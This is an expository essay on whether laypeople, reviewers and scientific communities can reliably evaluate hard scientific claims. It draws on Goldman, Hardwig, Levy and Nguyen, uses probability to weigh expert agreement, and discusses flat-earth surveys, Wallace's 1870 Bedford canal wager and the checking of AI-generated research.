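# Can people reliably evaluate scientific claims when evaluation is hard? Flat-earth belief, evolution denial and the checking of AI research

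## What does it mean to evaluate a scientific claim, and why is it sometimes hard?

To evaluate a scientific claim is to judge whether it is correct, as opposed to coming up with it. A referee evaluates a manuscript, a patient evaluates a diagnosis, and a whole discipline slowly evaluates a theory such as continental drift. Scientists also speak of checking or verifying a claim, and mean much the same. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001) traces the problem of evaluating claims to Plato's *Charmides*, where Socrates asks whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone who only pretends to be one.

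Most people have never checked most of the science they believe. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) lists things he believes without having the evidence for them, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his irregular heartbeat is a condition called premature ventricular contraction. He can imagine what it would take to get the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them, because there is too much evidence to gather in one lifetime and much of it is accessible only to people with long training.

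### Three judges

Whether people can evaluate scientific claims depends a good deal on who they are. Laypeople have no training in the field and usually meet a claim second-hand, in a news story or from a friend. Specialist reviewers know the field and judge new work before anyone has tried to build on it, typically for a journal or a funder, and either alone or with two or three others. The scientific community judges a claim over decades, often without any one member examining all the evidence. Its members use the claim in their own work, sometimes repeat the study behind it, and drop the claim if it repeatedly fails.

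The first two are roles, and the same person moves between them. A chemist is a specialist when she referees a paper on catalysts and a layperson when she hears a radio item about bridge safety. The difference is whether she has opinions of her own worth using. Goldman points out that a scientist can assess a colleague by comparing the colleague's views with her own on the same subject. A novice either has no views on the subject or has no good reason to rely on them.

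### Direct and indirect evaluation

Suppose a patient feels her heart skip beats, and her doctor tells her that these are premature ventricular contractions, extra beats that start in the heart's lower chambers. She could evaluate this claim directly, by examining the evidence and the reasoning. She would have to read the electrical trace of her heart, recognize this kind of extra beat, and know which other disorders look similar and how to rule them out. Or she could evaluate the claim indirectly, by checking whether the doctor is qualified, has been right before, or stands to earn money from the treatment, and whether a second doctor agrees.

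Goldman distinguishes direct from indirect evaluation more exactly for cases where an expert presents an argument. The listener evaluates directly if she gains good grounds for believing the premises and for thinking that they support the conclusion. She evaluates indirectly if she reasons from the expert's performance. For example, if one expert answers every objection and a rival leaves several unanswered, she may infer that the first knows more, and from this that the first is more likely to be right. Either inference can fail even if the other holds.

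Laypeople often cannot evaluate a scientific claim directly, and Hardwig distinguishes several reasons. The layperson has not done the inquiry that produced the evidence. She lacks the skill to do it and may lack the talent to acquire that skill (Hardwig offers his own struggle with freshman calculus as a reason to think he could never check relativity). Even if someone gives her the evidence, she cannot weigh it and may not even understand it. Only the first of these obstacles is a matter of time and access. Goldman calls statements in an expert's argument "esoteric" if a novice cannot determine whether they are true, and he presumes that they make up a large part of most expert arguments.

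Access to equipment does not solve the problem either. Hardwig quotes Michael Polanyi and Harry Prosch on a layperson who gets to use an observatory and makes an observation that contradicts the astronomers. Such a person could rightly conclude that he had made a mistake, as students do when learning to use the instruments. People who test a claim themselves also need reasons to trust their own test, and beginners have few.

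Hardwig argues that a rational layperson should normally defer to experts, even when her own objection still seems good to her, because only people with the experts' training can tell whether it is. He allows exceptions for experts who lie, have a stake in the answer or bow to pressure from colleagues. He also thinks it is sensible for a patient to ask around about the local cardiologists, but in his view this leaves her as dependent as before, since she now relies on the doctors she asked. He concedes that when the best experts disagree, the layperson has no rational way to pick a side and should suspend belief if she can. Goldman thinks this is too pessimistic. He argues that a novice who lacks the experts' reasons may still have reasons of her own for thinking that one expert's case is better than another's, and he names five sources of such reasons, including the arguments themselves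 and the experts' track records.

### What makes a judge reliable

"Reliable" can mean several things, and a judge may be reliable in one sense but not in another. The simplest measure is how often the judge's verdicts are right. Grundmann shows in *Experts* that we should ask more than this of an expert, because a person who suspends judgement on nearly everything in a field may hardly ever be wrong about it, but is no use to anyone with a question. A referee who rejects every paper is unhelpful in a similar way, even though he never lets an error through.

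Measuring a judge's reliability takes at least two numbers: the share of correct claims the judge accepts, and the share of wrong claims the judge accepts, called the false acceptance rate. A more cautious judge tends to accept fewer claims of both kinds, so a judge can usually improve one number at the expense of the other.

Even the two together do not tell a reader how far to trust a claim that has passed. That also depends on the base rate, the share of correct claims among all those that come in. Write *b* for the base rate, *t* for the share of correct claims accepted and *f* for the false acceptance rate. The share of accepted claims that are in fact correct is then

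*bt* / (*bt* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

A fairly good referee might accept 90% of correct claims and 20% of wrong ones. If half of 1,000 submissions are correct, the referee accepts 450 correct claims and 100 wrong ones, so about 82% of the accepted claims are correct. If only 100 submissions are correct, the same referee accepts 90 correct claims and 180 wrong ones, so only a third of the accepted claims are correct. The accepted claims are less reliable in the second case because fewer submissions are correct, even though the referee judges them just as well.

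Measuring *t* or *f* requires some other way of finding out which claims were correct, and for new research there often isn't one yet. Agreement between judges is often used in place of accuracy because it is far easier to measure, but it is a poor substitute. Two referees who accept everything always agree, and their false acceptance rate is 100%. We can't infer anything from two judges' agreement until we know why they agree, although if they contradict each other, at least one of them is wrong.

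Agreement among judges counts for a lot when they err separately. Suppose each of three referees passes 20% of wrong claims, and their opinions are conditionally independent, meaning that if you already know whether a claim is true, learning one referee's opinion doesn't help you predict another's. Then all three will pass the same wrong claim only 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If the second and third follow the first instead, the figure stays at 20%, and adding more followers doesn't lower it. Goldman gives two examples of this kind of dependence: a guru whose disciples believe whatever the guru believes, and a rumour that a listener hears from four people who all accepted it uncritically from someone else.

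Scientists are rarely disciples in that sense. But they read the same textbooks, use the same instruments and start from the same assumptions, and a mistake in any of these can lead them all to the same wrong answer even if nobody copies anyone else. Grundmann discusses a very large mistake of this kind. The ancient astronomer Ptolemy did not know that the Earth goes round the Sun, but Grundmann still counts him as an expert for his time. He does not count the phrenologist Franz Gall, who read character from the shape of the skull, because nobody can competently judge personality that way. A layperson of Gall's day would have found it hard to see this difference, since someone with only a reputation for expertise can look like a real expert.

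### Scientists as laypeople

Scientists, like the public, rely heavily on indirect evaluation, as Hardwig's best-known example shows. He reproduces the first page of a particle physics article from the early 1980s on the production of short-lived "charmed" particles at the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center. The article has 99 authors, one of whom, William Bugg, explained to Hardwig how they had done the work.

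The experiment belonged to a series that cost perhaps $10 million. Building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and about 50 physicists put in perhaps another 50 person-years collecting the data. The team split into five geographical groups, examined more than two million photographs, measured 300,000 promising events and found 47 that showed charm. One group took around 60 person-years to analyze about a third of the data.

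No one could have done all this alone, and many of the authors would not know how the team had reached a given number in their own article. All 99 were experimentalists, so none could have made the changes to theory that the result might call for. Most theorists could not have run the experiment, and neither group could have built the machine. Repeating the work alone would have been pointless in any case, because Bugg expected a better technique within three years.

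Hardwig admits that the example is extreme, though less so in particle physics than in other fields, but he finds the same structure wherever scientists build on results they cite. Suppose one researcher establishes *m* and another establishes *n*. A third, who trusts the first, derives *o* from *m*. A fourth, who trusts the second and third, combines *n* and *o* to reach *p*. None of them has all the evidence for *p*. Hardwig concludes that either people can know things second-hand or only the community, and no individual in it, has the knowledge. He leaves the reader to choose.

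The choice matters less to the reliability of science than the structure does. An error in *m* passes down the chain to people who are in no position to see it. Hardwig writes that bias and bad faith matter less among peers because "they will be found out". Yet he also observes that scientists repeat one another's experiments only if the experiment is important and something about it seems "fishy". The two remarks are consistent only if serious errors tend to look fishy to somebody. How often they do is an empirical question, and the reliability of science depends a good deal on the answer.

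### The argument from flat-earth belief and evolution denial

Some people still believe that the Earth is flat, and many more reject evolution. Yet the evidence for a round Earth and for evolution is about as strong as scientific evidence gets, and the public has had generations to look at it. One argument is that if human judgement fails even in these cases, nobody should rely on it to evaluate research that is newer, more technical and less well supported.

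The same facts can also be read the opposite way, as two successes for human evaluation. Astronomers settled the shape of the Earth in antiquity, and biologists settled well over a century ago that species descend from common ancestors. Hardly any specialist in either field disagrees. On this reading, the remaining disbelief reflects something about certain laypeople.

The pessimistic reading relies on how laypeople judge claims, but specialists would do the checking, so a pessimist has to show that specialists would have similar trouble. The optimistic reading relies on a scientific community that had decades or centuries to judge a claim, but someone who must decide this month whether to act on a new result has only a few reviewers.

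### Why it matters now

That second gap has become pressing because AI systems now produce research faster than people can read it. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems in mathematics. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, call the release industrial pollution. They argue that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading, criticising and reusing its proof, and that the human attention this takes is scarce. AI is also producing large amounts of research outside mathematics. Torres (2026), in *No. 036*, an issue of a newsletter on AI in science, describes a twelve-week study in which 936 AI agents produced 936 studies. Raters who did not know which studies were by AI scored them higher than recent human preprints for rigour but lower for novelty and significance. These scores record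 the raters' impressions and cannot be used to calculate a false acceptance rate.

Machines can do part of the checking. If someone has written a proof in the formal language of a program such as Lean, the program can confirm that each step follows. El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, argues that this is only the first of three layers. People still have to judge whether the formal statement means what the original question meant, and whether the result matters. For ten results that OpenAI published in August 2026, the machine-checked proofs came to 20.6 megabytes and the statements that needed a human reader to only 55.6 kilobytes. This left people with much less to read, but the statements contained 218 definitions written for the purpose, which only an expert could assess, and four weeks later the meaning of one of the ten results was still in dispute.

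AI may also be making human work more accurate. *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), a post by the mathematician Tim Gehrunger on Proofs and Prompts, reports that many colleagues now run their drafts through an AI model before posting them. In its chart of counterexamples found in mathematics preprints, 5.95% of 656 papers from before August 2026 had a major error, compared with 1.46% of 137 later papers. That is a large drop, but the later figure represents only two papers.

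Much research has no equivalent of Lean, including some that bears on whether AI is safe. Alignment research studies how to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) describes many of its tasks as "fuzzy", meaning that they lack clear criteria for success and that people make systematic errors when judging them. AI agents already do some alignment research. In an experiment at the AI company Anthropic, agents looked for ways to reduce failures such as deception in a model, and their best method beat ideas from experienced researchers. The experiment scored each method by the fraction of the gap to perfect performance that it closed. Fuzzy tasks have no such score, so someone has to read the work and judge it.

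## Can someone without expertise tell which expert is right?

A patient whose two cardiologists recommend opposite treatments has to choose between them without first studying cardiology. Goldman calls this the novice/expert problem, and asks how someone who lacks expertise, and will go on lacking it, can justifiably decide which of several rival experts to believe. He compares the novice to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses contradict each other. The juror did not see the crime, but he can find out whether each witness was there and how good the witness's eyesight is. Goldman asks whether a novice can run similar checks on a cardiologist.

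Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, argues that a novice who doesn't know which expert to trust would need expertise to apply any of five kinds of evidence properly: the arguments the experts give, how many other experts agree with each of them, credentials and other appraisals by people who know the field, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. His objection is more serious for some of these kinds of evidence than for others.

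### Arguments

An expert's argument contains "exoteric" statements, which a novice can check, and "esoteric" ones, which she cannot. Some esoteric statements use vocabulary she does not know. She understands others but still cannot check them, such as the statement that nitrogen oxides harm elderly people even at levels below the legal limit. She is also badly placed to judge how strongly the premises support the conclusion, especially when the rival expert says that they don't. Harris, in *Intellectual virtue signaling and nonexpert credibility*, rules out direct evaluation, since a layperson who could assess the arguments herself would not need to choose an expert.

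Indirect evaluation looks easier, because the novice only has to notice which expert leaves fewer objections unanswered. Goldman calls this dialectical superiority. The novice might also notice who answers faster and more smoothly, since an expert who has heard an objection before will have a reply ready. Goldman puts little weight on speed, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses are fast too. Levy thinks the same problem undermines dialectical superiority as a whole, because he expects a well-prepared debater to outperform a real expert every time, unless the expert is also good at debating.

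In a case Grundmann describes, the German Society for Pneumology published a position paper in late 2018, based on 400 studies, which concluded that nitrogen oxides harm elderly and sick people even below the legal limit. The lung specialist Dieter Köhler replied, with 113 co-signatories who were mostly doctors, that common sense refuted this. He argued that smokers inhale concentrations a million times higher and would all die within months if the society were right. When Köhler met an epidemiologist on a television talk show in January 2019, he was quick and pointed, while the epidemiologist awkwardly cited figures and one study after another. The audience was baffled, and Köhler came across as slightly more convincing, although he had never done research on nitrogen oxides and the overwhelming majority of specialists disagreed with him.

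One television debate cannot show how often the better debater is wrong, but Grundmann's reason for distrusting this kind of evidence applies to debates in general. If a novice gives credit for every reply, good or bad, a quack can do as well as an expert. To credit only the good replies, she has to know which ones are good, which puts her back to evaluating the arguments directly.

### Credentials and interests

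Goldman sees credentials as a form of agreement among experts. A university certifies a student once she has mastered the methods her teachers consider fundamental and accepts what they take to be the basic facts. So a degree is about as trustworthy as the field that awards it. Grundmann observes that people have successfully taught astrology and alchemy for centuries, and that their students could apply what they had learned to new cases.

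Even in a sound field, credentials often don't distinguish the two sides of a long dispute. Levy's examples include Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences who allied himself with people spreading doubt about mainstream science on behalf of industry. Grundmann adds that credentials reflect past competence. Peter Duesberg, for example, was a famous virologist before he began to deny that HIV causes AIDS.

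A novice can discover an expert's interests more easily than most other things about the expert, and those interests can matter a great deal. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with pharmaceutical sponsors. Some of that gap may exist because companies prefer to fund studies of drugs they already expect to do well, so a novice can't tell from the sponsor alone how much the funding affected the result.

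A bias that a whole field shares is much harder to spot. Researchers who compete with neighbouring fields for money may all exaggerate their findings to outsiders, and a second opinion from the same field will not reveal it. Climate sceptics accuse climate scientists, who depend on grants, of doing this. Levy thinks the usual reply, that a scientist who overturned the consensus on climate change or evolution would become famous, is weaker than it looks. Strong evidence against either theory, if any existed, would take many years and several laboratories to assemble, and a researcher who set out to find it would struggle to get money and collaborators. Levy doesn't believe that climate scientists or biologists are corrupt in this way, but he doubts that a novice who seriously wondered could find out.

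### Track records

Goldman thinks a novice's best evidence may be an expert's record of past success. Novices can sometimes judge that record even when they can't judge the expert's present claims, because some statements that only experts can check at first can later be checked by anyone. In 2000, only an expert could tell whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but on that day anyone in Santa Fe will be able to see whether it happens. If an astronomer gets many such predictions right, people can infer that she knows something they don't, even if they have no idea how she makes them.

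Repairs work in the same way. A car owner who could never have named the fault can see that the car now starts. Success is unlikely to be luck when there are many possible answers, as when a doctor has to pick one medicine out of tens of thousands, or engineers have to find a series of steps that puts a spacecraft on the Moon. A novice can then extend trust from the experts who have passed such tests to the people they train and recommend. This gives the novice a reason to respect some credentials and to count the opinions of other experts.

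But many track records are harder to check than a record of predicting eclipses. Levy gives the example of a mechanic who replaces a customer's brake pads. If the new pads work, the customer knows that the mechanic can fit brake pads, but not that the old ones needed replacing. On larger questions, even experts may not agree about what happened. One study estimated that the recession after 2008 led to more than 250,000 additional deaths from cancer in OECD countries, while other research finds that overall mortality tends to fall in recessions. A novice can hardly grade economists' predictions about a recession when experts disagree about its effects. Grundmann points out that some fields, such as history and mathematics, make few predictions that a layperson could check, and that scientists test many other predictions in laboratories, with results that outsiders can't interpret.

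### Counting the experts

If a novice can't judge the experts one by one, she might go with the majority. Goldman uses probability theory to show when this is a mistake. Let *T* mean that the claim is true, *F* that it is false, *X* that one expert believes it and *Y* that another does. How much the novice should learn from the first expert's belief depends on a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable that belief is if the claim is true with how probable it is if the claim is false:

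P(*X* | *T*) / P(*X* | *F*).

She multiplies her earlier odds on the claim by this number. An expert who is right 80% of the time has a ratio of 0.8/0.2, or 4, so even odds become 4 to 1. For two believers the ratio is

[P(*X* | *T*) / P(*X* | *F*)] × [P(*Y* | *X* and *T*) / P(*Y* | *X* and *F*)].

The term in the second pair of brackets is what the second expert, *Y*, adds. If *Y* is a blind follower who believes whatever *X* believes, both probabilities in the term are 1, so it equals 1 and the novice learns nothing new from *Y*'s agreement. This is true even if *Y* is exactly as accurate as *X*. Someone who agrees with *X* only 40% of the time also adds nothing if the figure is 40% whether *X* is right or wrong. *Y*'s agreement counts only if *Y* is more likely to agree with *X* when *X* is right than when *X* is wrong.

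Goldman describes two ways this can happen. *Y* may reach the conclusion separately, for instance by running a different experiment. Or *Y* may start from *X*'s reasons, look for flaws *X* overlooked, and agree only after finding none. So experts who rely on one another's work can still add to the evidence, provided they would sometimes catch one another's mistakes.

Suppose a novice thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false. A leader and ten followers say it is true, and three other experts say it is false. The leader and the three dissenters are each right 80% of the time, and their opinions are conditionally independent. If the followers are blind, meaning they would agree with the leader whether or not the claim was true, they add no evidence, and the eleven opinions in favour have a combined likelihood ratio of 4. Each opinion against has a likelihood ratio of 1/4, so the three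 together have a ratio of 1/64. The novice's odds become 4 × 1/64, or 1 to 16, so the probability that the claim is true is 1/17, about 6%.

If the novice wrongly takes the followers for ten more independent experts, she multiplies eleven 4s together and gets a ratio of over four million. Even after the three dissenters, her odds are 65,536 to 1. The table adds two cases in between. In both, every follower agrees with the leader when the leader is right, but when the leader is wrong, each follower sometimes disagrees, independently of the others.

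| What the novice assumes about the ten followers | Combined ratio of the eleven votes in favour | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| They always agree with the leader | 4 | 6% |
| Each would catch a mistake by the leader 10% of the time | 11.5 | 15% |
| Each would catch a mistake by the leader 25% of the time | 71 | 53% |
| They are independent experts, each right 80% of the time | 4.2 million | 99.998% |

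Ten followers who all agree are enough to cancel out the three dissenters, even if each follower catches only one mistake in four. The novice hears the same fourteen opinions in every case, so her answer depends almost entirely on how readily the followers would have objected, which she usually can't observe.

Goldman applies this to evolution. Even if creationists who present their view as science outnumbered evolutionary scientists, he does not think a novice would be justified in believing them, because he assumes that creationists depend more heavily on their opinion leaders. He adds the condition that the novice knows roughly as much as most philosophers do about how the two groups form their beliefs. A novice without that knowledge would see only that one group was larger. And if people she trusts had told her that biologists all repeat what their professors taught them, she could use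 Goldman's reasoning to discount the biologists.

The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice may assume experts are independent until she has evidence that they aren't. Goldman disagrees, since people who work in the same field very often share teachers or influences. Levy goes further, arguing, as Hardwig did, that scientists have to depend on one another. The healthy amount of deference differs from field to field, and Levy thinks only people in the field can tell when there is too much.

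David Coady argues in *When experts disagree* (2006) that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that its formal derivation relies on an illegitimate assumption. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* proposes a different test. If someone could have predicted with certainty that two or twenty experts would agree, their shared opinion counts only as much as one expert's. The agreement of blind followers is predictable in this way, so the 6% in the example is the same under Goldman's principle and Barnett's test.

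Grundmann argues that agreement is good evidence only if the people who agree are experts, so a novice needs some other way to identify the experts before counting their opinions.

### Cognitive islands

Whether someone without expertise can tell which expert is right depends partly on the field. Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, calls a field obvious if an average adult can recognize success in it. Axe-throwing is obvious because anybody can see whether the axe hit the target. Aeronautical engineering is also obvious. Passengers know that planes rarely crash, which gives them a reason to trust the profession and its licences even though hardly any of them can follow an engineer's calculations. In a subtle field, only people with expertise can tell good work from bad. Nguyen says he could not distinguish a good proof in number theory from mechanically generated garbage.

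Outsiders can sometimes evaluate a field they can't judge directly through a related field whose successes are obvious. In Nguyen's example, anyone can see that nuclear reactors produce power, so the engineers who design them must know what they are doing. Because these engineers rely on the results of particle physicists, a layperson has a reason to trust particle physics, and with it the degrees and rankings that particle physicists give one another. Nguyen calls this "indirect calibration", a term from the philosopher Philip Kitcher, who used it for scientists who rate a colleague by asking other colleagues whose judgement they have already tested.

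This method gives a layperson reason to trust the parts of a field that the engineers use. Reactors would run the same even if the 99 physicists in Hardwig's example had been wrong about charmed particles. A layperson might reasonably infer from physicists' good record elsewhere that they are probably careful here too, but that inference is weaker.

Some subtle fields have no link to an obvious one. Nguyen calls these cognitive islands, because only an expert in such a field can recognize another expert. He thinks morality and the appreciation of art are likely examples, and perhaps philosophy and macroeconomics. A field can also nearly be an island for a while, which he calls a cognitive swamp. His example is high-end finance before the mortgage crash, when outsiders could have tested the experts in principle but found it very hard in practice.

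A complete novice on a cognitive island cannot identify an expert. The philosopher Michael Cholbi concluded from this that moral experts are no use to anyone, since those who can identify them don't need them. Nguyen replies that most people who want advice are somewhere between novice and expert. A student may notice that her adviser keeps raising objections she hadn't thought of and, on reflection, finds better than her own reasons. She can thus learn that he is a better judge than she is while relying only on her own judgement.

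Relying on her own judgement also makes her vulnerable. Suppose she compares two advisers by how often they agree with her on yes-or-no questions. One is right 80% of the time and the other 20%, and all three err independently. If she is right 60% of the time, she will agree with the good adviser on 56% of the questions and with the bad one on 44%. If she is right only 40% of the time, these figures swap, and she will choose the bad adviser. Comparing more questions will only make her more certain of the wrong choice. Once she starts to defer to him, her own judgement will get worse, and so will her choice of the next adviser.

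Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber. Earlier research on echo chambers dealt with media figures who deliberately turn their audiences against other sources, and with audiences who prefer comfort to truth. In Nguyen's version, a person can be honest and hard-working, and often check her views with others, yet still be trapped because she lacks a test that does not depend on her own judgement. In most empirical fields, visible results and links to other fields supply such tests, and Nguyen thinks that these make the trap much less dangerous there.

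One possible solution is to listen to everyone instead of selecting advisers. Nguyen reports that the philosopher Bert Baumgaertner tested this in computer models and found that it worked only if confident people were also more likely to be right. Without that assumption, the most entrenched beliefs spread, whether or not they were true.

### Does choosing an expert take expertise?

Levy's general argument starts from epistemic trespassing, the philosophical term for passing judgement in a field outside one's own. A specialist in the evolution of viruses trespasses if she decides for herself whether a lockdown does more good than harm, and her judgement is unreliable despite her expertise. Levy argues that a novice makes the same mistake, with even less knowledge, when deciding which side of an expert dispute has the better arguments or the healthier consensus.

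Levy accepts that people use Goldman's five kinds of evidence and often gain knowledge by doing so, but he thinks they use them to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts well-known universities will trust a professor from one of them, and a climate sceptic extends trust in much the same way from different institutions. The sceptic may check credentials and funding just as carefully and still reach the wrong answer. If Levy is right, checking doesn't explain why one person believes the right experts and another the wrong ones, since both may have checked but one started with better sources.

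Doan Vu Duc, Quentin Hiernaux and Olivier Sartenaer read this as radical scepticism about learning from experts. Levy rejects the charge in *Knowledge about skepticism* (2026). He says that people can gain knowledge from experts and hold it rationally. He denies only that the five kinds of evidence can support this knowledge without prior trust. Watson also argues, in *Expert Authority and Objectivity* (2025), that the public is not equipped to judge disagreements between experts.

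Grundmann offers a simpler procedure, though he did not write it as an answer to Levy. The layperson should find out who belongs to the relevant scientific community and accept what the large majority of its members believe. She doesn't have to follow the debate. In the German case, viewers could have learned from a few minutes on Wikipedia that the epidemiologist did research on nitrogen oxides and that Köhler ran a hospital. Grundmann justifies the procedure on the grounds that science, when it works well, selects its members through long training, open competition and rewards for criticism. If laypeople learn that a science has stopped working this way, as genetics did in the Soviet Union under Trofim Lysenko, they should withdraw their trust.

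This would have given viewers the right answer, but it starts from trust in science as an institution, which a committed sceptic lacks. It also relies on someone to notice when a science goes wrong. Grundmann suggests that journalists can help, but some experts in the Reuters Institute's *A new vocabulary for journalism’s growing problem with expertise* argue that journalists usually can't assess technical claims either. Journalists instead rely on credentials, consensus, conflicts of interest and performance in debate, much as Goldman's novice does.

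A better reply to Levy combines Goldman's track records with Nguyen's indirect calibration and applies them to whole fields. People can see an eclipse arrive on time or a reactor produce power without trusting a university. Levy himself counts a field's bad track record as a sign that the field may be corrupt, so a good record should presumably count in its favour. He would probably respond that such evidence settles only easy cases. He argues that where people can judge a track record for themselves, they have generally done so already, and the dispute is over. He may be right about most ongoing disputes, but then his argument applies only to a limited set of contested questions, and laypeople still have good reasons to trust most established science. Belief in a flat Earth is an awkward case for him because it persists even though the tests are easy.

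A field's record helps much less in judging a new claim. *Expert authority and its assessment* (2025) distinguishes being an expert from having authority on a particular question. An expert has that authority only if her belief about the question is itself well founded, and even an excellent scientist can fail to meet this condition. People without expertise can't rely on a consensus instead while the claim is new, because the other specialists have not yet made up their minds.

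### When to ignore a convincing argument

A novice may also have reason to distrust her own judgment of the arguments. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013), the blogger Scott Alexander recalls reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who proposed a new version of ancient history based on catastrophes in the solar system. The book seemed obviously correct until Alexander read the rebuttals, which seemed so obviously correct that he felt stupid for having believed Velikovsky. The replies to the rebuttals then convinced him that Velikovsky was right after all, and this went on for several more rounds.

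Alexander learned to distrust his own judgment of these arguments by reading other cranks. Several were nearly as persuasive as Velikovsky, but their theories contradicted one another. One traced the story of Noah's Flood to the sinking of Atlantis and another to a shift in the Earth's orbit, so at least one had to be wrong. He could see this without knowing any ancient history. The contradictions gave him a rough measure of his false acceptance rate in the subject, which was very high. From then on he accepted what professors of archaeology said, however good the arguments against them sounded.

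This follows from the same mathematics as the case of the blind followers, though it may look like stubbornness. If false arguments about ancient history convince him as often as true ones do, being convinced has a likelihood ratio of 1, and he should keep his earlier opinion. A small difference in how often they convince him would hardly change this. If he found 95% of true arguments convincing and 90% of false ones, a theory that he gave a 1% chance before reading a convincing argument for it would still have only about a 1% chance afterwards.

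The policy makes sense only where a person's judgement is that poor. Alexander says he trusts his own reasoning in most matters, except in fields where he knows little and deceptive arguments are common. He thinks most people should be more cautious than he is, because a clever politician or salesman could otherwise talk them into anything. He also defends doctors who ignore exciting new studies until others have repeated and reviewed them, since so many medical studies turn out to be wrong.

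The policy also works only if a person's earlier opinion is worth keeping. Alexander kept the archaeologists' view, but someone who grew up among Velikovsky's admirers could follow the same rule and never listen to an archaeologist. Alexander also sees a drawback for society. He thinks people who take strange arguments seriously are more likely to become cranks or even terrorists, but are also the only ones who can discover that everybody else is wrong about something basic.

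## Why do some people still believe the Earth is flat when it is easy to test?

Anyone with a good telescope, three markers and a long straight canal can measure the curve of the Earth in an afternoon. Flat-earthers have taken part in tests like this since the nineteenth century, sometimes with a lot of money at stake, but the best-documented tests changed few minds.

### How many people believe it?

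Surveys give answers that differ roughly tenfold. In 2021 Lawrence Hamilton, a sociologist at the University of New Hampshire, asked 1,134 American adults whether they agreed that "The Earth is flat, not round". Carsey School of Public Policy's *Conspiracy vs. Science* reports that 10% did. In spring 2025 he put a slightly different statement to another 1,134 adults: "The Earth is flat, not shaped like a globe". The share who agreed was within a point of the earlier figure, and 24% either agreed or were unsure, according to Carsey School of Public Policy's *Can the Government Control Hurricanes?*

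The polling company YouGov found far fewer believers in 2018, but its published figures did not match the spreadsheet it sent to two researchers who asked for the data. Its press release reported that 2% of 8,215 Americans were firm flat-earthers. The spreadsheet covered 10,374 people, and only about 1.3% of them had agreed that they had "always believed" the world is flat, according to Scientific American's *Flat-Earthery, British Style*. The gap was wider for young adults. The press release said 66% firmly believed in a round Earth, while Scientific American's *Do People Really Think Earth Might Be Flat?* calculated 82.5% from the spreadsheet. YouGov never explained the difference. The word "always" was also a poor choice because it excludes recent converts. When YouGov asked a simpler question in Britain in 2019, 1% said a flat Earth was definitely true and 2% said it was probably true.

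Even a careful survey tends to exaggerate a belief this rare. Suppose that 1% of people really think the Earth is flat, and that 6% of respondents pick at random between "agree", "unsure" and "disagree". The random answers add two points to "agree", so about 3% of respondents agree, three times the true figure. If 50% of people held the belief, the same share of random answers would only change the result to 49%.

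Hamilton removed people who answered too fast or agreed with everything, but someone who is joking but answers carefully can pass both checks. Some respondents may also agree with anything that sounds like a conspiracy. In a 2011 survey, 10% endorsed a conspiracy theory that the researchers had made up about energy-saving light bulbs. Firm believers therefore probably make up closer to 1% or 2% of adults than 10%.

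### The Bedford Level wager

In January 1870 John Hampden, a flat-earther with a private income, bet up to £500 that no one could show a referee a convex railway, river, canal or lake. Alfred Russel Wallace, who had discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, took the bet. Wallace recalls in his autobiography that the geologist Charles Lyell encouraged him, thinking that a plain demonstration might stop "these foolish people". Each man deposited £500, and John Henry Walsh, the editor of *The Field* magazine, held the money.

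Hampden proposed a straight six-mile stretch of the Old Bedford canal in Norfolk, and asked for a referee of his own. Wallace agreed, as long as the man was not a personal acquaintance. Hampden chose William Carpenter, a printer whose book had converted Hampden to flat-earth belief, as Scientific American's *Wallace’s Woeful Wager* recounts. Wallace chose Martin Coulcher, a surgeon and amateur astronomer.

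Wallace planned to set three points at the same height above the water and look along them. He rested a telescope on the parapet of Welney Bridge, about 13 feet above the canal. On the Old Bedford Bridge, six miles away, he hung a white sheet with a black band at the height of the telescope. Halfway between, he put up a pole with a red disc at the same height and a second disc four feet lower. If the water were flat, the telescope, the upper disc and the band would line up, and the disc would cover the band. If the water curved, the middle of the canal would bulge upward and the upper disc would appear above the band.

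The size of the bulge follows from Pythagoras's theorem. Over a distance *d*, the surface of a sphere of radius *R* falls below a level line by very nearly

*d*² / 2*R*.

The Earth's radius is about 3,959 miles, so its surface falls 6 feet over three miles, and each end of the canal is 6 feet lower than the middle. The telescope, upper disc and band are all the same height above the water, so the upper disc should stand 6 feet above the straight line from the telescope to the band, whatever the height of the bridge. Air bends light slightly downward, which usually hides about a sixth of the curve and leaves the disc 5 feet above the line. The lower disc is four feet below the upper one, so both should appear above the band.

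On March 5, Coulcher drew what he saw through the telescope. Wallace estimated that the sketch showed the upper disc about five and a half feet above the line. Carpenter signed the sketch but said it proved nothing, because the telescope was not level and had no cross-hair. Wallace then borrowed a surveyor's level, a telescope whose cross-hair marks the horizontal line from the observer's eye. If the water were flat, the disc and the distant band would both sit on the cross-hair. Both appeared below it, and Carpenter cried "Beautiful!" and jumped for joy.

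He was pleased that the cross-hair, the disc and the band looked evenly spaced, because he thought this meant the three points lay on a straight line. But if they lay on a straight line from the eye, the nearest would hide the others. They would look evenly spaced on a round Earth. The disc is 6 feet below the level line at three miles, or 2 feet for each mile, and the band is 24 feet below it at six miles, or 4 feet for each mile, so the band looks twice as far below the cross-hair as the disc does. Refraction, the bending of light by the air, shrinks both figures in the same proportion.

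In *The Convexity of Water* (1870), the referees' reports in *The Field*, Carpenter also objected that Wallace had found only 5 feet of curvature when astronomers expected 24. Both numbers describe the same curve, but the 5 feet is measured from the straight line joining its ends and the 24 feet from the level line at one end. In *Letters to the Editor Concerning the Bedford Canal "Flat Earth" Experiment*, Wallace invited him to put three oranges in a straight line on Waterloo Bridge and try to make the middle one appear above the far one.

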